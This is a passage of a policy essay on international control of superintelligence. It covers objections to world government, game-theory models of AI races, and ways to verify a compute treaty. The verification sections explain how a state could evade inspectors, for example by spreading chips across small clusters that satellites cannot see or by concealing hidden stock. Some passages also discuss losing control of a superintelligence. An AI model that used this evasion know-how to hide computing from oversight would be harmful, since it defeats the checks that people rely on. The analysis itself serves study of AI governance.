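Bostrom replied to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might give better protection against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, but he worried that it might later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

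There is little historical evidence on how likely that decay is. *Singleton*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tentatively concludes from past regimes that dictatorships are not very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But it concedes that we have no example to learn from of a large, modern democracy without outside rivals.

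### Lerner's defense of separate states

Craig Lerner, a law professor at Caplan's university, doubted that global institutions would handle global dangers well even if they stayed free. Lerner (2018) took the title of *The Tower of Babel Revisited* from the Genesis story in which people build a tower toward heaven and God scatters them by confusing their languages. He read the story as suggesting that humanity benefits from being divided.

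Lerner's historical examples are mostly national successes. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb quickly under American political control, with minimal British help. NASA, which Congress funds and oversees, has done most of the work of finding asteroids near Earth. The United States went to the Moon because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Lerner argued that an international body answers to no clear group of voters, and that officials who believe they are saving humanity may trample on dissenters. He thought tyranny by such a body should count as a possible global catastrophe in its own right.

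In each of these examples, one country could do the job alone. Americans could look for asteroids without anyone's consent, but they cannot make the world safe from AI just by holding back their own development of it. The atomic bomb is also an awkward model, because building it started the nuclear arms race. Accountability to a nation's own voters does not help foreigners, who would also die if its AI project went wrong. Lerner acknowledged that harm across borders is the usual argument for central rules.

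He also argued that experts in a single institution tend to converge on one view, and that separate teams are more likely to find an answer. If ten independent teams each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This is a good reason for many groups to work on AI safety, but the same calculation is a reason not to have many groups building superintelligence, since each project adds its own chance of catastrophe.

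Lerner assumed that small groups could do dangerous AI research cheaply and in secret, and that inspectors would therefore need very broad powers. This objection is weaker now that leading systems need large data centers. He doubted that scientists would give up pioneering experiments unless governments made them, yet for AI he proposed voluntary guidelines like those biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

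### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

In the fall of 2025 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, brought the argument to a much wider public. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, whose rise, in Christian tradition, comes shortly before the end of the world, and recordings soon leaked. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel predicted that the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as people who "argue for world government to stop science", and called such people the Antichrist's legionnaires. He thought such an international system was already visible in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. He considered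 the United States both the most likely seat of a one-world state and the center of resistance to it.

*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the economic argument behind the theology. Without growth, the argument goes, people fight over a limited pool of resources. AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future, so societies should accept more risk from it.

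Thiel has since given the lectures in Paris, Rome and Nashville. Hundreds attended the first Nashville lecture, in September 2026, where the organizers allowed no journalists, pens or notebooks, as Motycka reported in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*. In Nashville Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting public fear of AI, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Several people who run AI companies take a different position. In the same month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him.

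Critics have pointed out that Thiel's Antichrist looks much like the people who want to regulate his businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, added that the theory closes debate, since nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith if its supporters are serving the Antichrist. Thiel also misdescribes his opponents, which is a more serious problem than his financial interest, since that interest does not make him wrong. Yudkowsky has asked for a treaty among separate states, and Bostrom himself listed the dangers of a singleton. Without the theology, Thiel's warning is close to Caplan's, that frightened people may hand over power they cannot take back. But Caplan was writing about political unification, and Thiel extends the warning to AI regulation in general without showing how regulation leads to unification.

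### Why a ban need not become a government

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies. They have banned chemical weapons and limited nuclear ones without becoming totalitarian, and a ban on superintelligence would add little to what they do now. Inspectors could leave ordinary people alone because they would be looking for very large groups of specialized chips, which use huge amounts of electricity. The ban would also apply to governments themselves.

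This is a good answer to the claim that any treaty amounts to world government, but it is less convincing about how little the ban would intrude. The same page says that if chips and methods keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a home laptop in ten years. To prevent that, governments would also have to restrict research, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

Caplan feared that a limited agency might grow into a political union. He imagined a global environmental agency that gradually took over much of its members' economic policy, and he cited the European Union as an example of gradual unification. But Britain left the European Union in 2020, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants for decades without becoming a government. Caplan's fear would be harder to dismiss for the transnational agencies that Hughes proposed, because they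 could call on military force.

A world authority could also be federal, with elected leaders, open records and regions that govern themselves. Under the test in *Singleton*, such safeguards settle whether to unify only if the risk of tyranny would outweigh the gain in safety from unifying when they are absent, but not when they are present. Showing that a federal world government would be safer than a centralized one is therefore not enough to settle the question.

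Refusing to unify also carries a risk of tyranny. Bostrom warned that whoever wins the AI race might impose a singleton on everyone else. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the leader could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this. His view is easier to accept if progress is gradual than in a hard takeoff, when even a short lead might be decisive. Hughes made the more general point that "there are also risks of anarchy" in a December 2008 talk, *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, when he answered a speaker who had stressed the risks of government.

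### Fear as an obstacle to joining

States that fear a world authority will not join one, even if their fear is exaggerated. When Einstein campaigned for world government after the Second World War, four Soviet scientists attacked the idea as a front for American imperialism, as Lerner recounts. The Soviet Union was the country Einstein most needed to persuade.

A state will be more willing to join if it has a veto, a right to leave and an army of its own. But each of these makes it easier for that state to break the rules. Great powers would have reason to stay out of an authority strong enough to stop them, and weakening the authority to reassure them would leave it unable to stop them.

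Suspicion of world government can also harm much weaker agreements. Any treaty on AI would need the support of President Trump and Vice President Vance, and Thiel has close ties to both. People who suspect that limited agencies are only a first step can point to Hughes. In 2007 he proposed agencies for a few technologies, but in his 2008 talk he said he had written an essay in 1978 on why the world needed a single government and had "never really changed my mind".

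Negotiators could ease this suspicion by listing exactly what a treaty forbids and requiring every member's consent before any agency can add to the list. But AI changes quickly, as Hibbard's outdated limit on computing speed shows. If any member can block additions, the list may soon stop covering the dangerous machines.

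## Does competition leave states no choice but to race?

Competition leaves states no choice only if racing to build advanced AI is a state's best move whatever its rivals do. A simple game-theory model can test this. Whether racing is the best move depends on what a state expects to gain from winning, how dangerous it thinks the AI is, and what it expects its rivals to do.

### A game for two states

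Suppose two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

Each state does better by racing. If its rival holds back, racing earns it 4 instead of 3, and if its rival races, racing earns it 2 instead of 1. So both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does little to help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make holding back the better choice, and the case for a world government is that only a common authority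 could reliably impose one.

But these payoffs leave out the danger that made people want to control AI. Suppose that racing, by one state or both, has probability *p* of ending in a disaster worth 0 to both. A lone racer then expects 4(1 − *p*), which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back if *p* is above 1/4. Above that level, a state whose rival holds back should hold back too. Racing is still the best reply to racing if *p* is below 1, because a state that holds back alone faces the same risk of disaster and expects 1(1 − *p*) instead of 2(1 − *p*).

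When *p* is above 1/4, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Neither state wants to cheat a rival that is holding back, but each will race if it expects the other to. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). A state that puts the risk of disaster at 30 percent has to be about 78 percent sure that its rival will hold back. At a risk of 40 percent it has to be 50 percent sure, and at 50 percent only 33 percent sure. Even imperfect verification can supply some of this confidence.

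In the game, a disaster is also worth only slightly less than being left behind, which is worth 1. Most people would rate human extinction much lower. If a disaster is worth −6, a state does better to hold back when its rival holds back, once the risk passes 10 percent.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, gives the general rule that racing against a restrained rival is no longer worthwhile once the risk of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Here *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from a disaster, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. This threshold is 50 percent for someone who thinks a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, and 10 percent for someone who thinks it would be nine times as bad. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses if both sides hold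 back.

Losing matters more if the two sides only slow down. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, one of two countries always builds AGI, and each chooses only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first country to build it gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerated. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

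(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust problem if the left side is smaller than *c*. Suppose that first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone then adds 0.25 × 8 = 2 to a country's expected payoff, so both countries will accelerate unless the shared cost is more than 2. What counts is the gap between first and second place, and governments could narrow it by agreeing in advance to share the benefits. They would need a treaty for that, but they would not need to merge.

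In the two-state game, the risk of disaster is the same whether one state races or both do. The LessWrong post similarly assumes that only the winner's machine can cause the disaster. If each project instead carries its own independent risk *p*, two racing states both survive with probability (1 − *p*)². In the two-state game, racing against a racer is then worth 2(1 − *p*)², and holding back is worth 1 − *p*. A state should therefore hold back when *p* is above one half, even if its rival races. The competitive-pressure argument fails in this range, but few leaders think that each project is more likely than not to end in disaster.

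### How enmity affects safety

Real projects can also choose how many precautions to take, which the two-state game leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

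Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads the other in capability by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff from winning that way is about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower will therefore stay behind as long as

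*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors state the same result. For a lead of 0.2 it gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row the follower gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or not, so it has no reason to take the extra risk.

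All three rows have the same lead and the same number of teams. Only the enmity changes, and the risk falls from 80 percent to zero as enmity decreases. Armstrong and colleagues mention merging into joint projects as one way to lower enmity, along with building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and agreeing on common aims. Political unification would help to the extent that it made the teams less hostile or reduced their number. But states can be close allies without uniting, and factions under one government can be hostile enough to fight a civil war.

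The model also covers larger numbers of teams and teams that know less about each other. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
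| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lower with fewer teams in every column of the table, although the paper shows that extra teams can reduce it when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capability. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every case.

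This result is weaker evidence against inspection than it appears, because it concerns knowledge of who is ahead. Inspectors would mainly check whether states were keeping a promise, and the teams in this model cannot make promises. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The model has other limits. Teams choose their safety level once and never react to each other afterward. Its enmity scale stops at 1, which leaves out a government that would rather risk a disaster than see its rival win.

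### Whether racing serves a state's own interests

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that, if they are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

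One danger of racing is war, because a nuclear power that expects a rival's AI project to make its deterrent useless has reason to attack the project's data centers before the project is finished. The racing state could avoid this in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might keep the project secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might be content to wait because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

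Even if the state avoided war, it might lose control of the machine. Katzke and Futerman argued that only a very sudden leap in ability could produce a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with slower progress or interfere with it. But a sudden leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the machine. And if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the machine could dominate their own country as well as its enemies, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend.

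For these reasons they saw the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. That threshold depends on the numbers they chose, but it shows why they thought verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

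They also showed how a state that understands the danger might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than a loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, the same government would wait.

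Katzke and Futerman went further, suggesting that fear of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement. This is the weakest part of their case, because it relies on every government continuing to see the danger the same way. They were also optimistic only about controlling superintelligence, and thought controls on AI in general were unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart.

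In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how bad a disaster has to look before a moratorium serves a state's own interests, for two states that can either race or pause. They assumed that a winner who raced would have a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster and that a winner who paused would have none. They measured the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

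Their formulas give two thresholds for the cost when two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If the cost is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does, so they face a problem of trust. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Both thresholds fall if losing is less bad. They drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning. They also fall if the technology is less certain, because racing then gives a state less of an advantage. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubles and the winner still takes the whole prize, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

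When states are unevenly matched, the leader may pause while the laggard races. In the model, this happens at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6 if one state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and the other conditions stay as they were at first. The leader has little reason to take risks because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues called this outcome "Subversion". People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponents' earlier actions.

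The word "pause" is slightly misleading in this model, since a state that pauses can still win. Mutual pausing is therefore closer to very careful development than to a permanent ban. States would give up more under a treaty like MIRI's draft, which asks them to forgo superintelligence for decades, and the thresholds might be higher.

Roussel and colleagues thought the conditions for a moratorium seemed limited but were improving, because experts, governments and the public had grown more worried about losing control of AI. But much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. The American government's later rejection of global control suggests that public concern does not quickly change how leaders weigh the risks.

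Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubted that the two leading states, the United States and China, were fully committed to a race. Writing in October 2026, they saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they found little sign in China's public behavior that it was trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on exporting advanced chips, which a state in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. But they warned that American talk of a race could push China to start racing.

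In a trust dilemma, a state races because it expects its rival to. A government that announces that a race is under way, perhaps only to win support for its own AI companies, therefore gives its rival a reason to start racing.

The "triple risk" in the title is that the United States might lose the race, set off a war, or help create a machine that nobody can control. Rendall and his co-authors were less sure about war than Katzke and Futerman were. They found it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, and they thought officials might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They expected the risk to grow if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

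They also recommended that states share ways to make AI safer, which requires neither a treaty nor much trust. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has good reason to share the safety methods it finds. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing would make a race less dangerous even if the race continued.

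### Leaders who doubt the danger

States act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster, but one government puts it at 10 percent. In the two-state game, that government expects 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from racing alone and only 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. A better-informed rival that sees this will race too, since racing is still its best reply. One government that underestimates the danger is therefore enough to bring back the race. Even if both governments see the danger, they may still race if neither knows that the other sees it.

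A government might also accept that AI is dangerous but think its own project is safer than anyone else's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "Saviour's Trap". If each state puts the risk from its own machine at 10 percent and the risk from its rival's at 50 percent, each again expects 3.6 from racing alone. Both will race, each believing it is protecting the world from the other. The paper suggests that the trap can arise without prejudice, because states that invest different amounts in safety research really do carry different risks.

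Leaders may also want to win badly enough to accept a high risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War reasoning of "Better dead than Red". A commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging could see it as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The post's author doubted that government leaders thought this way, but said the heads of AI companies might.

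States are unlikely to hold back without a shared sense of danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds risks that threaten both countries and build up over time.

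### Progress that rivals cannot see

A state that is willing to hold back if its rival does may still race because it cannot tell what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied this problem with a model of two profit-seeking firms, though they thought it might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research.

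If firms' strategies depend only on how far each firm and safety research have progressed, racing is the only stable pattern when the danger is low. When the danger is high, the only stable pattern is "pacing", in which a leader far enough ahead of safety research pauses until that research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, much as in the two-state game. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. But even very fast safety research does not rule out a race, because each firm may still expect the other to race.

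Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each firm could hide its newest AI for a fixed time before releasing it. The longer the delay, the harder pacing became to sustain, because a firm that broke the pattern could build a larger lead before its rival responded. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that more information about rivals could make a race more dangerous. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see. Early knowledge of cheating helps to prevent it when a state can respond, but when no one can respond, learning that a rival is close behind only makes the leader less careful.

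The second case could arise if progress became too fast for a state to respond. In a hard takeoff, inspectors who reported monthly might discover a violation only after it had decided the race.

### Many developers

Trust is also harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose a state needs to be at least 50 percent sure that nobody else will race, and it is 95 percent sure of each rival separately. With ten rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the state can hold back too. With twenty rivals, the chance falls to about 36 percent, and the state should race.

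In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) found a similar pattern among companies. Each company gains commercially by moving faster but bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so these figures are better evidence of the value of a common rule than of the actual risk.

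Each company has a stronger incentive to race when more companies compete. A single company that slows down achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partially. Gan also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

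A government can impose a common rule on companies in its own country, so the harder question is how many governments have to agree. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most countries could not build a leading system today because the United States and China hold most of the necessary computing power, so a two-player game is a fair approximation for now. But Rendall and colleagues expected that better algorithms would eventually let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would bring in far more players.

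### Profits before the dangerous level

Most of these models treat the race as a contest for one prize at the end. But a country that develops AI faster also gets better medicines, software and weapons along the way. It might break an agreement for these earlier gains even if it did not want to build superintelligence.

Abraham and colleagues added such gains to their model. In each round that AGI does not arrive, both countries collect what their progress so far has earned them. Suppose the expected cost of accelerating toward AGI exceeds the expected benefit by 1, so that neither country would accelerate for the sake of AGI alone. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country will still break away if doing so earns it more than 1 extra per round in the meantime. If the chance is only 10 percent, an extra gain of about 0.11 is enough, so a country is more easily tempted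 when the danger seems distant.

That calculation assumes that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If countries can punish each other, restraint may be easier when AGI is distant, because they have longer to benefit from cooperating. Each could threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever did. But the threat deters a country only if it would be worse off when both accelerate. With ordinary commercial AI, faster progress in both countries could make both richer, in which case the threat would not deter either of them.

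A ban on all advanced AI would require states to give up these gains, and the competitive-pressure argument is probably right that many would refuse. A rule that covered only the most dangerous systems would leave most of the gains in place, so states would have less reason to break it. But it could work only if inspectors could tell forbidden projects from permitted commercial ones.

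## Can an agreement be checked and enforced without a common government?

Hughes, McGinnis and Yudkowsky all assumed that AI research would have no equivalent of a uranium plant for inspectors to visit. Shulman and Armstrong, in an outline for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, concluded that checking compliance with a treaty would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers across every member's territory.

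This assumption about hardware was a large part of why a world government looked necessary. An agency that watched every programmer and every computer would have to be able to enter any building and read any file in any country, and few states could allow that and still consider themselves independent. Hughes's plan to watch the whole global network came close to requiring such an agency. But if inspectors need to watch only a few hundred or a few thousand buildings, states can admit them without giving up much else, as they already do at nuclear plants.

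Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined the claim that competition between countries would defeat any regulation, and discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Shulman did not conclude that control was hopeless. He and Armstrong later argued that states have stronger reasons to agree on controlling AI than on controlling nuclear weapons, because they would gain more from it, though they would also find it harder to do. In their view, one more nuclear power is a tolerable threat because deterrence is stable, but an AI that rapidly improved itself would endanger every state, either by accident or by giving its owner overwhelming power.

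### Data centers that outsiders can find

Developers now train the leading models on specialized chips in very large data centers. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should have more than twice New Carlisle's present power by 2028.

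Epoch AI has no right to enter any of these places. It finds them through company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. It believes about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

The supply of chips is also easy to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Building a factory for leading AI chips in secret is not feasible at present because it would be too large and complex.

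But today's data centers are easy to find partly because nobody is hiding them. Developers put their chips in one place because that is efficient, while a developer violating a treaty would have reason to spread them out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They recommended tracking the chips rather than relying on a search for secret buildings.

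Research needs far less hardware than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knew of no method that could find every cluster of that size worldwide. Such research makes limits on computing power go out of date. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at large scale. A secret research group would therefore eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

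Finished models are even harder to control. Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind the leaders. Anyone can download them, and no inspector can recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also train it further for much less than the original cost, so MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations on further training. A model can also become more capable without any more training if its owner lets it reason for longer on each problem.

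### How small a secret project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of known chips, bringing new chips under supervision, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two will remain manageable even if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Satellite images reveal data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for a 2,000-square-meter building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip cluster fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity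 records also become less useful as clusters shrink, because perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers in the world exceed 10 megawatts, while millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips.

These findings concern sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that a determined state might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

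How much a hidden cluster matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits ranging from 10^24 operations, in MIRI's proposal, to 10^27, in plans by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The rough training times below assume that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and that every chip runs at full speed. Real training runs take perhaps two or three times as long.

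| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling like a hotel's |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years | Large cooling plant on a small building |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months | Very large cooling plant and power supply |

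Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a limit of 10^27 operations, because a cheat would need a cluster that is difficult to hide, but little to enforce a limit of 10^24. MIRI accepts the harder task because a low limit leaves a margin for error. Companies had already trained models beyond 10^24 operations by 2025 without disaster, so a state that secretly broke that limit would probably still be far from building a dangerous system, although better algorithms shrink this margin every year.

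A register of chips would help more than satellites at this scale. Inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery to a supervised site. This poses no new technical problem, but inspectors would also have to count the chips already in use. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If no new chips escaped the register, this hidden stock could not grow, and it would become less competitive as it aged.

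### Checking what known chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must make sure nobody uses them for a forbidden run. The simplest method is to visit, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. States could start this immediately. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. Chips could also report their positions by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay in the reply limits how far away a chip can be. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer.

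A data center could account for its computing much as a company accounts for its money. The operator would declare every job the chips had run. Inspectors would rerun a sample to check the declarations, and use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of that total, too little would remain for a secret training run.

In thirty days, 10,000 H100s at full speed can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A run of 10^24 operations would use only about 4 percent of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the site's work to rule one out. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent.

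Limiting the connections between chips might avoid this problem. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggested grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The sets could run models for customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. They thought engineers could set up these limits with small changes to existing equipment. The limits would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train models over slow connections, which is why MIRI wants to restrict that research.

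*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Any one of the six could in principle verify an agreement, and a state that cheated would have to defeat them all. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the technical equipment, and until they do, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around it. Relying on a chip's security features also means trusting the company that made the chip.

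As a fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that if inspectors cannot tell what a data center is doing, its operator turns it off and the inspectors check that it stays off. This is reliable but expensive, and a state that depended on the site for hospitals, banks and software would resist it. Better technical checks matter largely because they would let ordinary work continue.

Whistleblowers could expose secret AI projects without any new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crime 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for secret AI projects, with asylum for the informer's family. If each member of a secret project had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure, and one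 with 20 people an 18 percent chance. A government would also reduce the chance of exposure by choosing loyal staff and threatening them. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project may need very few people.

A law can reduce forbidden research even where inspectors cannot see it. Scher guessed that criminal penalties would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. That would slow improvement in algorithms, but the penalties would not deter a government running its own secret project.

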